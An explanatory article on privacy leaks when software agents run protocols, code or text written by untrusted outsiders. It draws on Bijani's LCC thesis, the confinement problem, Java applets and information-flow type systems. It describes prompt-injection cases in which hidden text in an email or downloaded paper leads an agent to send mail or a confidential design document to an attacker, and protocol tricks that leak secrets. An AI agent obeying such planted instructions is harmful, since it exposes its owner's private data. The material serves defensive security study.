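# Privacy risks when agents run protocols or code received from untrusted remote agents

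## What does it mean for an agent to run instructions written by someone else?

A software agent is a program that works on a task for a person or an organisation with some independence. It opens files, queries databases, exchanges messages with other agents and chooses its next step based on what it finds. Agents with different owners need a common procedure before they can work together, and often one party writes it and the others adopt it. A hospital's agent might download the steps for convening a meeting of specialists, or a programmer's agent might install a package of instructions for a task it has never done. The *executing agent* is the agent that runs such instructions while holding private data. The *remote author* is the outside party who wrote them, whom the agent's owner has no reason to trust.

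An executing agent's private data includes files and messages, and usually credentials (such as passwords and access keys) and a memory of earlier tasks. Its decision rules are also private, though easy to overlook. For example, a seller could profit from knowing the highest price a buyer's agent will pay. In *Securing Open Multi-agent Systems Governed by Electronic Institutions*, a doctoral thesis on systems that any agent may join, Bijani (2013) counts decision rules and policies among the private knowledge that an adversary may try to extract.

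### Code, formal protocols and plain text

*Received instructions* are anything from a remote author that the executing agent acts on. The simplest case is program code. An interpreter, a program that carries out other programs step by step, runs on the agent's own machine and executes a package or a script from a website. The programming language fixes what each line means, so in principle a reader can work out what the code will do with a given input.

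A formal protocol also goes through an interpreter, but it coordinates several agents at once. Bijani worked with OpenKnowledge, a peer-to-peer system in which agents could write and share such protocols and take part in ones from agents they did not know. Each protocol, called an *interaction model*, gives every participant a role and lists, in order, the messages that role sends and receives. When an agent takes a role, the interpreter on its machine unpacks the role's definition, finds the next step and updates the state of the interaction. Some steps carry a constraint, a condition that must hold before the step can go ahead. The interpreter checks constraints against the agent's internal state, which can include private data, and sometimes does so through a component that is private to that agent. The remote author never sees this component, but does choose which constraints the interpreter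 checks and which message the agent sends when a constraint holds.

Plain text is the newest form of these instructions. A *protocol document* describes a protocol in prose that a language model can read and implement. A *tool server*, often a third party's program, offers an agent tools and text describing them. A *skill* is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to learn a task.

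Text can cause actions because an agent runs in a cycle, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes as the agent loop. A program sends the language model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model only produces text, and the program acts on that text by, for example, opening files or sending mail. A stranger's words can therefore steer the agent if they appear in a tool description or a tool's result.

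Code and interaction models do nothing until somebody starts them, but a language model may act on instructions in text as soon as it reads them. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They predict the next fragment of text in the same way whatever the prompt contains. In the post's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and the model may follow a sentence calling for approval that an applicant has hidden in a CV. The hidden sentence is a *prompt injection*, meaning text from an outsider that a language model treats as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that web pages, emails, documents and even images can carry such text. An injection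 does not work every time, because a model can respond differently to the same input, but it can make an agent act on instructions that its owner never chose to run.

### Why running differs from receiving

When an agent runs instructions written by someone else, they run with that agent's own permissions. If another agent sends a hospital's agent a message asking for a patient's record, the hospital's agent can check who is asking and refuse. But if the hospital's agent runs instructions it was sent, and one of the steps opens the record, the request comes from the hospital's agent itself, which is authorized to make it.

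Security engineers call this weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a privileged program makes a privileged request on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. David C argues that engineers can fix the classical kind, but that language models are inherently confusable. On this view, designers should assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call.

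In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The person who wrote that email has no access to the mailbox, but the agent can both read it and send mail because the user's task requires it.

### What instructions can do to data

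Reading means that private data enters a computation that the remote author has shaped, as when the agent opens the mailbox. Modifying means changing, deleting or adding to what the agent holds. One example is an installation step that overwrites files in a protected directory. Another is an attack that Bijani calls knowledge injection, in which false facts in an agent's knowledge base distort its later decisions. Transmitting means that data, or something computed from it, reaches a place where an outsider can observe it.

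An agent can transmit information through an action that most people would call reading. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a design for a safer command line for AI agents, gives the example of fetching a web page. The request sends the page's address to the server, so if the address contains confidential text, the server's owner receives it.

Their main scenario combines all three. A user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with the user's own project, which has a confidential design document. One of the papers the agent downloads contains instructions to install a comparison program. The installation overwrites protected files. The program then reads the design document and sends its contents to the attacker's server.

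Paths like this one start at a *source*, a point where private data enters a computation, such as the design document. They end at a *sink*, a point where data can leave for an outsider to see, such as a web request or an outgoing email. Willison warns users about nearly the same arrangement when he says that an agent is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

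To follow data from source to sink, researchers attach a *label* to each piece, a mark that records how secret it is or how far its origin is trusted. The simplest secrecy label has two values, public and secret. A finer scheme, which Kim and colleagues use, makes the label a set of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then a summary of both may go only to the people in both sets:

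{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Trust labels combine just as strictly, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. The label depends on where the data came from, so nobody has to detect that a particular mail is malicious. In the office example, the mail is labelled untrusted because an outsider could have written it.

### Which parts the executing agent can trust

A threat model sets out which parts of a system a defender relies on and what the adversary can do. Bijani assumes that the interpreter of the interaction models and the machines that run it are trustworthy. The adversary attacks by writing or publishing a malicious interaction model. The reverse danger, in which a hostile host reads or alters a program sent to it, is a separate problem with its own literature.

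For language-model agents, Costa and colleagues and Kim and colleagues make similar trust assumptions. They trust the agent's configuration and the model, and they assume that adversaries cannot observe exchanges between the agent and the model. Adversaries can plant text in the web pages, product reviews or mail that the agent reads, and they can observe some effects of the agent's actions, such as a request that arrives at their own server. Trusting the model means assuming only that the adversary has not tampered with it; the model may still fail to recognise a harmful instruction.

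Both papers also assume that tool descriptions can be trusted, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes the same of the tools' implementations. These assumptions suit a company that writes its own tools. They fail when an agent connects to a stranger's tool server, because the remote author supplies both the description and the code. Guarantees that depend on these assumptions therefore do not cover such an agent. It can rely on its own machine and interpreter, but not on anything the remote author wrote.

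### From borrowed programs to applets

The problem is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer program that calls a service program owned by someone else. The customer must give the service some data for it to do its work, and Lampson assumed that the customer could already block the service's access to everything else. The service could still harm the customer in two ways. It might not perform as advertised, in which case the wrong output would be evidence for a complaint. It might also leak the customer's data to the service's owner, generally without any sign that it had done so. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

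The note lists ways data can escape. The service could store the data until its owner calls, write it to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. More subtly, it could encode the data in its bill, since the owner must get a copy. A restricted format for bills would reduce that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. (A web address can leak data in a similar way, because the agent has a legitimate reason to send it and it has room for extra data.) The service could even signal to another program by varying its load on a shared computer.

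A program that isn't allowed to call any other program cannot leak, but Lampson dismissed total isolation as impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The supervisor, roughly today's operating system, must be trusted. Bijani makes the same assumption about the interpreter forty years later. Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Agents that keep files and memory between sessions do not meet that condition.

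The web made it routine to run a stranger's program. Sun Microsystems released the Java language in mid-1995 as part of its HotJava browser. Java introduced applets, small programs that a browser downloaded with a web page and ran on the reader's computer. Sun's security notes for the browser, *HotJava(tm)*, listed among the risks that applets might "grab files and throw them over firewalls". To limit such risks, Java ran applets in a sandbox, a restricted environment for downloaded code. According to Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025), an applet could not access anything on the local system without the user's permission and could open network connections only to the server it came from.

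Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found that early browsers failed to enforce the network rule. In their example, Charlie writes an applet, Bob likes it and puts it on his web page, and Alice visits the page. The applet then sends Alice's information to Charlie without any help from Bob. Browser makers patched several of the flaws, but even correct enforcement would have left a gap. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, observe that a malicious applet can leak a secret by communicating with the server it came from. The sandbox permitted that connection, and an applet author who ran the server needed no other.

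Browsers no longer support applets. Version 24 of Java's development kit permanently disabled the component that enforced the sandbox, and InfoQ (2026) reported the release of version 26, which removed the applet interface. An agent with a command line starts with fewer restrictions than an applet did, since it can access files and the network and run further code.

### Why access control and encryption do not settle the matter

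Access control determines which people and programs may open a file, but Sabelfeld and Myers point out that it does not control what a program does with the contents afterwards. An owner could try to grant access only to programs that will not leak the contents, but access control offers no way to identify those programs. Encryption similarly protects data on its way between two parties but does not limit what the recipient does after decrypting it. Firewalls let some traffic through in both directions and do not determine whether that traffic reveals a secret.

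A medical example from Bijani shows how private data can leak even when an access check works correctly. An interaction model for meetings about breast cancer patients allows a specialist to request a patient's record. The agent in charge of the data verifies the specialist's credentials and sends the record. Later in the protocol, a nurse who has no right to see the record asks the specialist for it, and the protocol's next step makes the specialist's agent send it without another check. Encrypting both messages would not have prevented the leak, because it came from the order of steps in a protocol that someone else wrote and the specialist's agent followed.

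Preventing this requires rules that still apply to the record after the specialist has lawfully received it. Enforcing such rules is called *information-flow control*. The nurse's case is comparatively easy because the record itself is sent, which is an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, an outsider infers a secret from which action an agent took, even though nobody sent the secret. Noninterference, the strictest standard, rules out both kinds of flow by requiring that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe.

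## How can a received protocol reveal a secret that it never sends?

A protocol can reveal a secret by making an agent send a harmless message only when the secret has a certain value. The recipient knows this condition, so it can infer the secret when the message arrives. Bijani constructed several examples in the Lightweight Coordination Calculus (LCC), the language of OpenKnowledge's interaction models. LCC is so compact that one of these attacks takes only eleven lines.

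### Roles, messages and constraints

An LCC interaction model consists of clauses, each of which defines one role. A clause gives the role's name, an identifier for the agent playing it, and then the role's steps. In a step, the agent may send a message, receive one or take on another role. The word *then* puts two steps in order, and *or* offers a choice between them. If the condition on the first option holds, the agent does not try the second. LCC programmers write loops by including a role as one of its own steps, so that the agent starts it again.

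A constraint on a protocol step makes the agent consult its own knowledge. The OpenKnowledge online manual gives a simple example with two roles, a requester and an informer. The requester sends a question, and the informer replies only if the condition know(X) holds, meaning that it knows X. In *Open Knowledge*, by Robertson, Giunchiglia and colleagues, agents can check constraints with different software or even by asking a person.

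A language for coordinating agents needs conditions like know(X), because most useful replies depend on what the replying agent knows. Such a condition becomes a privacy risk when an untrusted agent chooses it and the replying agent's answer to it is confidential.

OpenKnowledge made it easy for agents to run protocols written by strangers. The *OpenKnowledge Manual* (Dupplaw, Besana and Robertson, 2008) describes a 36-month project that began in January 2006, with six European universities and institutes as partners. An agent with a task searches the network by keyword, much as a person searches the web, and receives protocols, called interaction models, that other participants have written. According to the online manual, users can run a model without knowing how it works inside, just as they would a program. A single fixed protocol for everyone would be easier to secure, but Bijani considers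 it too rigid for uses such as emergency response and healthcare.

Before joining an interaction, an agent compares the constraints in the role it wants with the functions in its own software library. In the process Robertson and colleagues describe, the agent can subscribe to the role if its functions cover the constraints. The names can differ, because a matching component links each constraint to a similar function. This comparison shows that the agent can answer the constraints, but not whether it should answer them for a stranger.

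Once every role has a subscriber, the network's discovery service picks an agent at random to coordinate the interaction. The coordinator runs the model on its own machine. When it reaches a constraint, it sends the constraint to the agent playing the relevant role, which returns true or false, along with any values it has filled in. The coordinator therefore learns the result of a private check, whatever messages the agents send later. Bijani's threat model assumes the machines running the interpreter are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover this exposure. The examples that follow show what another participant can learn even if the coordinator is honest.

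### The protein laboratory

For the main example, Bijani adapted a protocol from a DNA-sequencing model in the OpenKnowledge project. A researcher's agent queries the agents of several laboratories that study proteins. Each laboratory will answer some questions but keeps secret, for commercial reasons, which pairs of well-known proteins combine to activate a particular gene. The adversary publishes the protocol and then plays the researcher. The laboratory's agent is the executing agent.

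Lines 1 to 7 set out the researcher's role:

- Line 1 names the role and gives it a list of laboratories.
- Line 2 takes the first laboratory on the list and sends it a question that names a protein, X.
- Line 3 waits for a reply that names a protein, Y.
- Line 4 processes X, Y and the identity of the laboratory.
- Line 5 starts the role again with the rest of the list, and lines 6 and 7 end it when the list is empty.

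Lines 8 to 11 set out the laboratory's role:

- Line 8 names the role.
- Line 9 receives the question about X.
- Line 10 sends the reply that names Y, on the condition Combine(X, Y).
- Line 11 starts the role again, ready for another question.

The leak is in line 10. The laboratory's agent cannot evaluate Combine(X, Y) without consulting its private knowledge. If the two proteins combine, it sends the reply, and otherwise it does not. The researcher knows what line 10 requires, so the arrival of the reply is enough to establish the secret:

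reply arrives ⇒ X and Y combine

Both protein names are public, so a filter that searched outgoing messages for confidential material would find none here. The secret is the relationship between the two names, which the message does not state.

The researcher may also learn more than a yes or no. According to the OpenKnowledge manual, constraints often supply the values in a message as well as determine whether the agent sends it. If the laboratory's function works like that, the researcher doesn't have to guess a partner for X, because the laboratory's agent will look one up and name it.

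Silence is weaker evidence than a reply, which proves that the proteins combine. Line 10 offers no alternative, so a laboratory whose check fails sends nothing. But agents on an open network can also crash or leave without warning, and the researcher cannot tell these cases apart, so silence only suggests that the proteins do not combine.

### Explicit flows: the secret itself moves

The leak in the protocol for breast cancer meetings is more obvious. A variable called Record holds the patient's data, and tracing it from the data handler's message in line 5 to the specialist's message in line 14 shows that the data reaches the unauthorised nurse. Tracing variables doesn't expose the leak in the protein model, because no variable there contains the secret.

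To define explicit flows precisely, Bijani labels every term in a protocol low (public) or high (secret). Information may stay at its level or move from low to high, but never from high to low. An explicit flow can break this rule in three ways.

The most direct leak is a message that carries a secret to a public agent, meaning one with a low label. The sender, receiver and message can each be public or secret, which gives eight combinations. Bijani forbids the three in which the message is secret and at least one agent is public. A public agent may not send a secret even to a secret agent, because it should not have had the secret.

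A constraint can also copy a secret into a public variable. Bijani's example assigns the value of SecretID, a secret number, to a variable labelled public. A later step could then send that variable without appearing to send anything secret. This leak is harder to spot because the protocol contains only the constraint's name and arguments. The code that implements the constraint is elsewhere, possibly in a remote web service, and Bijani leaves it to the programmer to make sure that this code does not leak secrets.

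Finally, a protocol can assign a secret role to a public agent. This links secret information to an agent that should not have it, even before anyone sends a message.

### Implicit flows: the choice of action gives the secret away

The reply from the protein laboratory is an implicit flow. In Bijani's one-step example of this mechanism, an agent sends a public message to a public agent only if SecretID is at most 10. The message's arrival therefore reveals that SecretID is at most 10, and its absence reveals that SecretID is greater than 10, provided that nothing else has stopped the message.

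Another of Bijani's examples removes that uncertainty by having the agent send a message in either case. If SecretID is no greater than a public number X, the message contains X. Otherwise, the agent sends the same kind of message containing 1. As long as X is not 1, the content reveals whether SecretID is greater than X, so an agent cannot protect itself just by always replying.

These two examples disclose only the result of one comparison, but a protocol with a loop can disclose the secret's exact value. In the version Bijani describes, a counter starts at zero and the role keeps restarting with the counter one higher, until the counter has passed SecretID. The agent then sends the counter, which equals SecretID + 1, to the public agent. In a similar example, the agent sends a message each time round the loop. The recipient could find the secret by counting these messages, even if they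 were all identical and contained no number.

Bijani's general rule, derived from these cases, is that a secret condition must not control a public action. Line 10 of the protein model breaks this rule because Combine(X, Y) is secret and the reply is public. The manual's harmless-looking informer would also break it if the fact that the informer knows something were confidential. The rule therefore depends on someone having labelled the conditions correctly, and a laboratory that labelled Combine(X, Y) as public would get no warning.

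### Leaks through whether a run ends

Some protocols can leak a secret without sending any message. In Bijani's example, a role's only step is to start the same role again if SecretID is not 0, so the run ends only if SecretID is 0 and otherwise continues forever. An adversary who sees the run end therefore learns that SecretID is 0.

This channel is less convenient for the adversary than a message because the adversary needs some way to observe that the run has ended. In OpenKnowledge, the coordinator is best placed to do that. While a run continues, the adversary also cannot tell whether it is looping forever or just slow. Even so, the leak is hard to rule out, and the type system that Bijani designed to catch explicit and implicit flows does not cover it.

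### Changing data in order to read it

So far the adversary has only observed what an agent does with the knowledge it already has. An adversary who can alter that knowledge can learn more. In network security, a probing attack means injecting traffic into a victim's network and analysing the results. *Probing Attacks on Multi-agent Systems from Electronic Institutions* (Bijani, Robertson and Aspinall, 2011) adapts the idea to agents that run shared protocols.

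In an active probing attack, an adversary tries to learn an agent's private facts or decision rules. The adversary asks the agent for a decision, adds a fact to the agent's knowledge base, and asks for the same decision again. If the answer changes, the new fact affected the decision, and the adversary can infer something about the private rules and facts that the agent combined with the new one.

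LCC allows this because a constraint can both test and change what an agent knows. A constraint on an outgoing message must follow from the agent's current knowledge. For an incoming message, Bijani's account of the interpreter requires only that the agent can make the constraint true, so receiving a message can lead the agent to accept something new.

In Bijani's template for the attack, the adversary supplies different facts in each of three rounds and asks for the same decision each time. The agent refuses twice, then agrees in the third round. By comparing the three answers with the facts it supplied, the adversary can deduce that a particular secret fact is true. No single answer would reveal the secret, and the agent might give each one freely. In the talk *Security in Open Multi-agent Systems*, Bijani (2011) used a vendor's agent as the victim, and the decision was whether to agree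 to a sale.

The attack depends on a strong assumption, stated explicitly in the thesis, that the injected facts can change the agent's decisions. If the agent did not believe strangers, it would give the same answer every time, and comparing its answers would reveal nothing. Believing them also exposes the agent to knowledge injection, so changing its beliefs is both a way to read private data and a harm in itself.

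In *Intrusion Detection in Open Peer-to-Peer Multi-agent Systems*, Bijani and Robertson write that probing attacks are possible because languages such as LCC do not distinguish private data from public data and have no mechanism for controlling leaks during an interaction. An interpreter can therefore follow a malicious protocol correctly and have no reason to stop.

### How serious are these attacks?

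Bijani places these attacks in a wider taxonomy with three levels. At the top level are four kinds of harm:

- Disclosure violates confidentiality.
- Modification violates integrity.
- Denial of service violates availability.
- Fake identity violates accountability.

The next level separates traditional techniques from modern ones, and the lowest identifies the target: the sender, the recipient or the information passing between them. Bijani and Robertson's peer-reviewed article *A review of attacks and security approaches in open multi-agent systems* presents a classification of this kind.

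The traditional disclosure techniques are read attacks, which include interception, as in the protein example, and attacks on provenance, the record of who has dealt with whom. The modern techniques are probing attacks, which include active probing and the ontology attack. An agent's ontology is its structured map of concepts and the relations between them. The agent keeps the whole map confidential but answers questions about small parts of it. An adversary can rebuild the map by starting at the top and asking for the subclasses of each concept in turn.

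The thesis scores seventeen attacks with DREAD, a Microsoft method for assessing risk. Each score is the average of ratings on five factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Interception has the highest score, tied with link flooding, which overloads the connection to an agent.

| Factor | Interception | Active probing |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 3 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | 3 | 2 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 1 |
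| Affected users | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.6** | **2.0** |

These numbers are Bijani's judgement, based on attacks reported in the literature and on experience of real-world security. Nobody measured how often the attacks succeed or how much they cost. The thesis offers the ratings as a sample for a generic system and advises assessors to adjust the weights for their own systems.

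The ranking is also sensitive to small choices, because changing one factor by one point moves an average by 0.2. The thesis suggests that a damage rating of 3 might mean an adversary gains full control, such as an administrator's powers, and that a 2 could mean a leak of sensitive information. The protein attack would rate a 2 on that scale, but the table gives interception a 3. A 2 would lower interception's average to 2.4.

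The categories are not firm either. Bijani presented the same protein protocol as a probing attack in the 2011 talk, but the later thesis classifies it as interception. The scores also predate agents built on language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that growing networks of these agents could turn single privacy leaks into cascades.

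## Can a protocol be checked for leaks before an agent runs it?

A program can check an interaction model for leaks before any agent runs it, as long as someone first marks which terms are secret. LCC suits this check because it has few constructs and a model sets out its messages in advance. Bijani designed a checker, security-typed LCC, in the 2013 thesis. Aspinall, Robertson and Bijani (2018) published a journal version, *Secure information sharing in social agent interactions using information flow analysis*.

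A type system gives every expression in a program a type and rejects combinations that break its rules. In many languages, for example, the type checker rejects code that multiplies a number by a name. The types in security-typed LCC record levels of secrecy, and the checker rejects a model if secret information could reach a public agent.

### Labelling the terms

The first step is to label the terms in the model. Each label has the form label(Term, Level), where Level is h (secret) or l (public). The labels can go in a separate file, so an agent's owner can label a stranger's protocol without editing it or relying on the stranger's labels. Terms without a label default to secret.

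Bijani's two levels form a lattice with the order l ≤ h. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two levels have a lowest level at or above both and a highest level at or below both. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed lattices as a common way to describe systems that restrict information flow, and expected them to lead to automatic checks on programs.

A label means something different on an agent than on a message. Outsiders must not learn a secret message, whereas a secret agent is one that may learn it. Bijani permits these combinations:

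| Sender | Receiver | Public message | Secret message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Public | Secret | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Secret | Public | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Secret | Secret | Allowed | Allowed |

### The typing rules

The table covers explicit flows. To catch implicit flows as well, the checker has to compare each action with the condition that controls it. Bijani adapted a type system that Volpano and Smith had designed for ordinary programs in 1997. In the definitions below, τ (tau) stands for either level:

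- A message has type τ if nothing in it is above level τ.
- An agent has type *agent τ* if its level is τ or higher.
- A constraint has type *con τ* if its name and everything it reads are at level τ or lower.
- An operation, such as sending a message, has type *op τ* if everything that receives information from it is at level τ or higher.

Some expressions have more than one type under these definitions. A public message also has type h, because nothing in it is above h, and a secret agent also has type agent l. The reverse does not hold, so a public agent never has type agent h and a secret constraint never has type con l.

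The rule for sending requires one level that fits the sender, the message and the receiver. In symbols, Γ is the list of labels, ⊢ means that a type follows from those labels, *this* is the agent whose clause the checker is examining, and M => A means sending message M to agent A:

If Γ ⊢ this : agent τ, Γ ⊢ M : τ and Γ ⊢ A : agent τ, then Γ ⊢ (M => A) : op τ.

This rule reproduces the whole table. If the message is secret, τ must be h, so both agents must be secret too. If the message is public, τ can be l, which any pair of agents satisfies.

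The rule for conditionals requires a level that fits both the constraint C and the action it controls:

If C has type con τ and (M => A) has type op τ in the context Γ, then (M => A <- C) also has type op τ in Γ.

Everything the agent tests must be at or below τ, and every recipient must be at or above τ. An agent can therefore test a secret before sending a message only if the recipient is allowed to learn secrets.

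A choice needs an extra precaution. An agent tries the second option only when the condition on the first has failed, so the second action also depends on that condition. Bijani's rule for two options, D1 and D2, therefore takes D1's constraint into account when it checks D2:

If Γ ⊢ D1 : op τ and Γ, constraint[D1] ⊢ D2 : op τ, then Γ ⊢ (D1 or D2) : op τ.

### Checking the protein laboratory's protocol

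These rules detect the leak in line 10 of the protein protocol, where the laboratory's agent replies only if Combine(X, Y) holds. Suppose the laboratory labels the researcher, the messages and the protein names as public, and its own agent and Combine as secret.

The reply passes the sending rule, because a secret agent may send a public message to a public one. That operation has type op l, and it cannot have type op h because the researcher is public. The constraint has type con h, and it cannot have type con l because Combine is secret. The conditional rule needs a τ that satisfies both requirements:

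level of Combine ≤ τ ≤ level of the researcher

h ≤ τ ≤ l

No level does, so the checker rejects the clause. If the protocol also told the agent to send a refusal when the proteins do not combine, the choice rule would reject the refusal for the same reason.

The laboratory could then label the researcher as secret if it trusts the researcher with the answer, or label Combine as public if it is willing to disclose which proteins combine. It could also ask for a protocol whose reply doesn't depend on Combine, but the researcher would have little use for one. Bijani also allows declassification, a deliberate exception that lowers the level of a secret.

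Unlabelled terms count as secret by default, which protects data but also lets unlabelled outsiders receive it. If the laboratory labelled nothing, the researcher would count as secret, and the checker would accept line 10 because a secret condition may control a message to a secret agent. The laboratory must label every outsider as public for the check to protect it. Bijani also suggests that a program could infer a constraint's level from its arguments, but that would fail here because both protein names are public.

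### What the proofs establish

The standard these rules aim at is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from a group of users G. If w_u is what user u sees after w, then G does not interfere with another group G′ when:

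for every w and every u in G′, w_u = P_G(w)_u

In other words, deleting everything G did would not change what anyone in G′ sees. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file. If the commands that create, change or delete the file do not interfere with a user, no one can use those commands to change what that user reads from it.

This definition assumes that secrets enter through commands, but a laboratory's agent already knows its secrets when a protocol starts. Bijani's version therefore compares two runs of the same clause. Γ1 and Γ2 are the contexts of the two runs, and O1 and O2 are the messages they send:

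If Γ1 ≈ₗ Γ2, then O1 ≡ₗ O2.

The symbol ≈ₗ means the contexts contain the same public terms, and ≡ₗ means a public observer cannot tell the outputs apart. The protein protocol violates the intent of this test because two laboratories could look identical to the researcher until one replied and the other stayed silent, and that difference would reveal whether the proteins combine.

Bijani proves two theorems about the type system. *Progress* means that a well-typed expression, one that satisfies the typing rules, either has finished or can take another step, provided that the agents can evaluate their constraints and the necessary messages arrive. *Preservation* means that the expression is still well typed after each step. Together the theorems show that the interpreter will not turn an approved protocol into one that breaks the typing rules, but they do not show that the rules prevent leaks.

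Two further results come closer to that. "No read up" means that a message or constraint at level τ contains nothing above τ. Confinement means that an operation at level τ delivers nothing to a recipient below τ. Bijani then argues for noninterference using the sending rule. If the receiver is secret, a public observer sees no message. If the receiver is public, the message must be public too, so the observer sees the same message in both runs. Noninterference matters most to the laboratory but has the briefest argument, because the thesis works through only the sending rule and describes the other cases as similar. The remaining cases for progress and preservation have their own appendices.

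Bijani evaluated the system by proof instead of running it on many interaction models. Proofs give a stronger guarantee and do not require a large collection of protocols with known flaws. But they cannot show how often the checker would reject harmless protocols, or how well ordinary users would label protocols.

### Checking before a run or during it

A static checker examines a protocol before it starts and follows every path the protocol could take. A dynamic, or run-time, checker is part of the interpreter and examines each step as the agent reaches it. Bijani designed both versions and built a prototype of the run-time one.

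A case study on cloud computing shows how the two can differ. An overloaded computer asks a less busy one to take over a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can move between physical ones. The less busy computer replies "ok" if it has enough spare capacity and "not ok" otherwise. Its capacity is secret and the overloaded computer is public, so either reply leaks information about the capacity.

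In the run that Bijani traces, there is not enough capacity. The interpreter skips the first reply, which carries the secret condition, and moves on to the refusal, which has no condition of its own. The run-time checker approves every step and the refusal goes out. The static checker examines both options and rejects the protocol at the first reply.

Bijani's remedy is a stack that records the level of each condition while the agent is on a branch that depends on it. With the stack, the run-time checker would also block the refusal. The basic version of the checker can also find a problem too late. By the time it rejects a step, the agent may have changed its state or carried out earlier steps that it should not have. Even a block can leak information, because an adversary who sees the run stop may infer that it had reached something secret. Users can switch the checker to a mode that only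 records violations, but this mode does not prevent leaks.

*Information Flow Safety in Multiparty Sessions* (Capecchi, Castellani and Dezani-Ciancaglini, 2011) describes a run-time monitor that can safely run some programs a static type system would reject. The monitor blocks a process that tries to take part in a public communication after receiving or testing a secret. It does this before the message enters the queue, so nobody can read it. In the paper's example, patients using an online medical service should send private questions on a secure form, but a careless patient might send them in the clear. A static type system rejects the whole program because this could happen, while the monitor lets careful patients continue and stops a careless one before the question is sent. The paper also proves that if the monitor never blocks any run of a program, the program satisfies a form of noninterference.

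Static checking rejects some harmless protocols because it cannot determine which conditions will hold. In one of Bijani's examples, an agent sends a secret only if a number is smaller than itself. This condition can never hold, but the checker still rejects the protocol. Exploring every path also takes longer than following one.

Open networks are also difficult to check because the checker needs every label before the run starts, when nobody may know which agents will join. In the cloud example, the checker rejects one clause because it tells a public agent the amount of resources the overloaded computer needs, a figure labelled secret. Bijani suggests either changing the code or relabelling the figure as public, and shows that relabelling makes the clause pass. Relabelling doesn't change the protocol itself, so the checker's result is reliable only if the labels are correct.

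Bijani also suggests combining the two approaches by checking a protocol statically and, if it fails, letting the user run it anyway under the run-time checker. Without the stack, this is a weak safeguard because the run-time checker misses implicit flows, so it would not catch one that the user had already been warned about. Costa and colleagues study what run-time tracking can enforce for agents built on language models, where there may be no formal protocol to check in advance.

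### Leaks that the type system misses

Even the static checker ignores leaks through termination, because its version of noninterference compares only runs that succeed.

Constraints are a more practical problem, because the checker cannot inspect the code that implements them. As a solution, Bijani suggests writing constraints in Jif, a version of Java that tracks information flow.

The labels must also show which arguments a constraint changes, because the checker cannot work this out from the text. By default, it treats a constraint as only reading its arguments. For example, the typing rules reject the constraint that copies SecretID into a public variable only if someone has marked that variable as one the constraint changes. This default is unsafe for a protocol from a stranger, who could choose constraints that exploit this gap.

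Probing attacks, in which an adversary plants facts and compares the agent's decisions, can also pass the type checker. Bijani's example labels the decision and the replies public, so each reply satisfies the rules even though the replies together reveal a secret fact. Goguen and Meseguer likewise exclude from their approach anything an observer can infer by combining permitted information.

Bijani proposes a separate method for these attacks. It translates the protocol into logical statements that record which facts the adversary adds and what answers come back. Counterdog, a theorem prover from Microsoft Research, then determines whether the secret follows from these statements, as it does in the example. But the translation depends on the kind of attack and needs human judgement, so Bijani could not fully automate it for every case. A check before the run must also consider every possible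 answer, and a check during the run may find the leak only after it has happened.

### Making the author supply a proof

In Bijani's scheme, the receiver does all the work of checking a stranger's protocol. Proof-carrying code moves most of that work to the author. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed it so that an operating system could run programs from untrusted sources. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the process in more detail:

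1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do and the conditions under which it may do it.
2. The author writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The receiver works out from the program and the policy what the proof must establish, and then checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

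The receiver needs to trust only its own proof checker and policy, and does not have to know who wrote the program. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula and Lee describe generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty. Their first examples were network packet filters, small programs that select data arriving over a network. Necula's later example is an assembly-language function of about fifteen instructions that adds up the numbers in a list. Its author must state what stays true each time the function's loop repeats and also supply the proof. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) applied the idea to software agents.

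A valid proof guarantees only what the policy requires. The policy for the list function ensures that the function reads only valid memory and returns a number. Code that met a similar policy could still carry out line 10 of the protein protocol and reveal which proteins combine. To prevent this, the laboratory's policy would have to require noninterference. Noninterference is harder to prove than a rule about memory because it compares different runs, while a rule about memory applies to each run separately. The laboratory would also have to publish the policy, which would show strangers which of its conditions are secret.

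### Checking all the participants together

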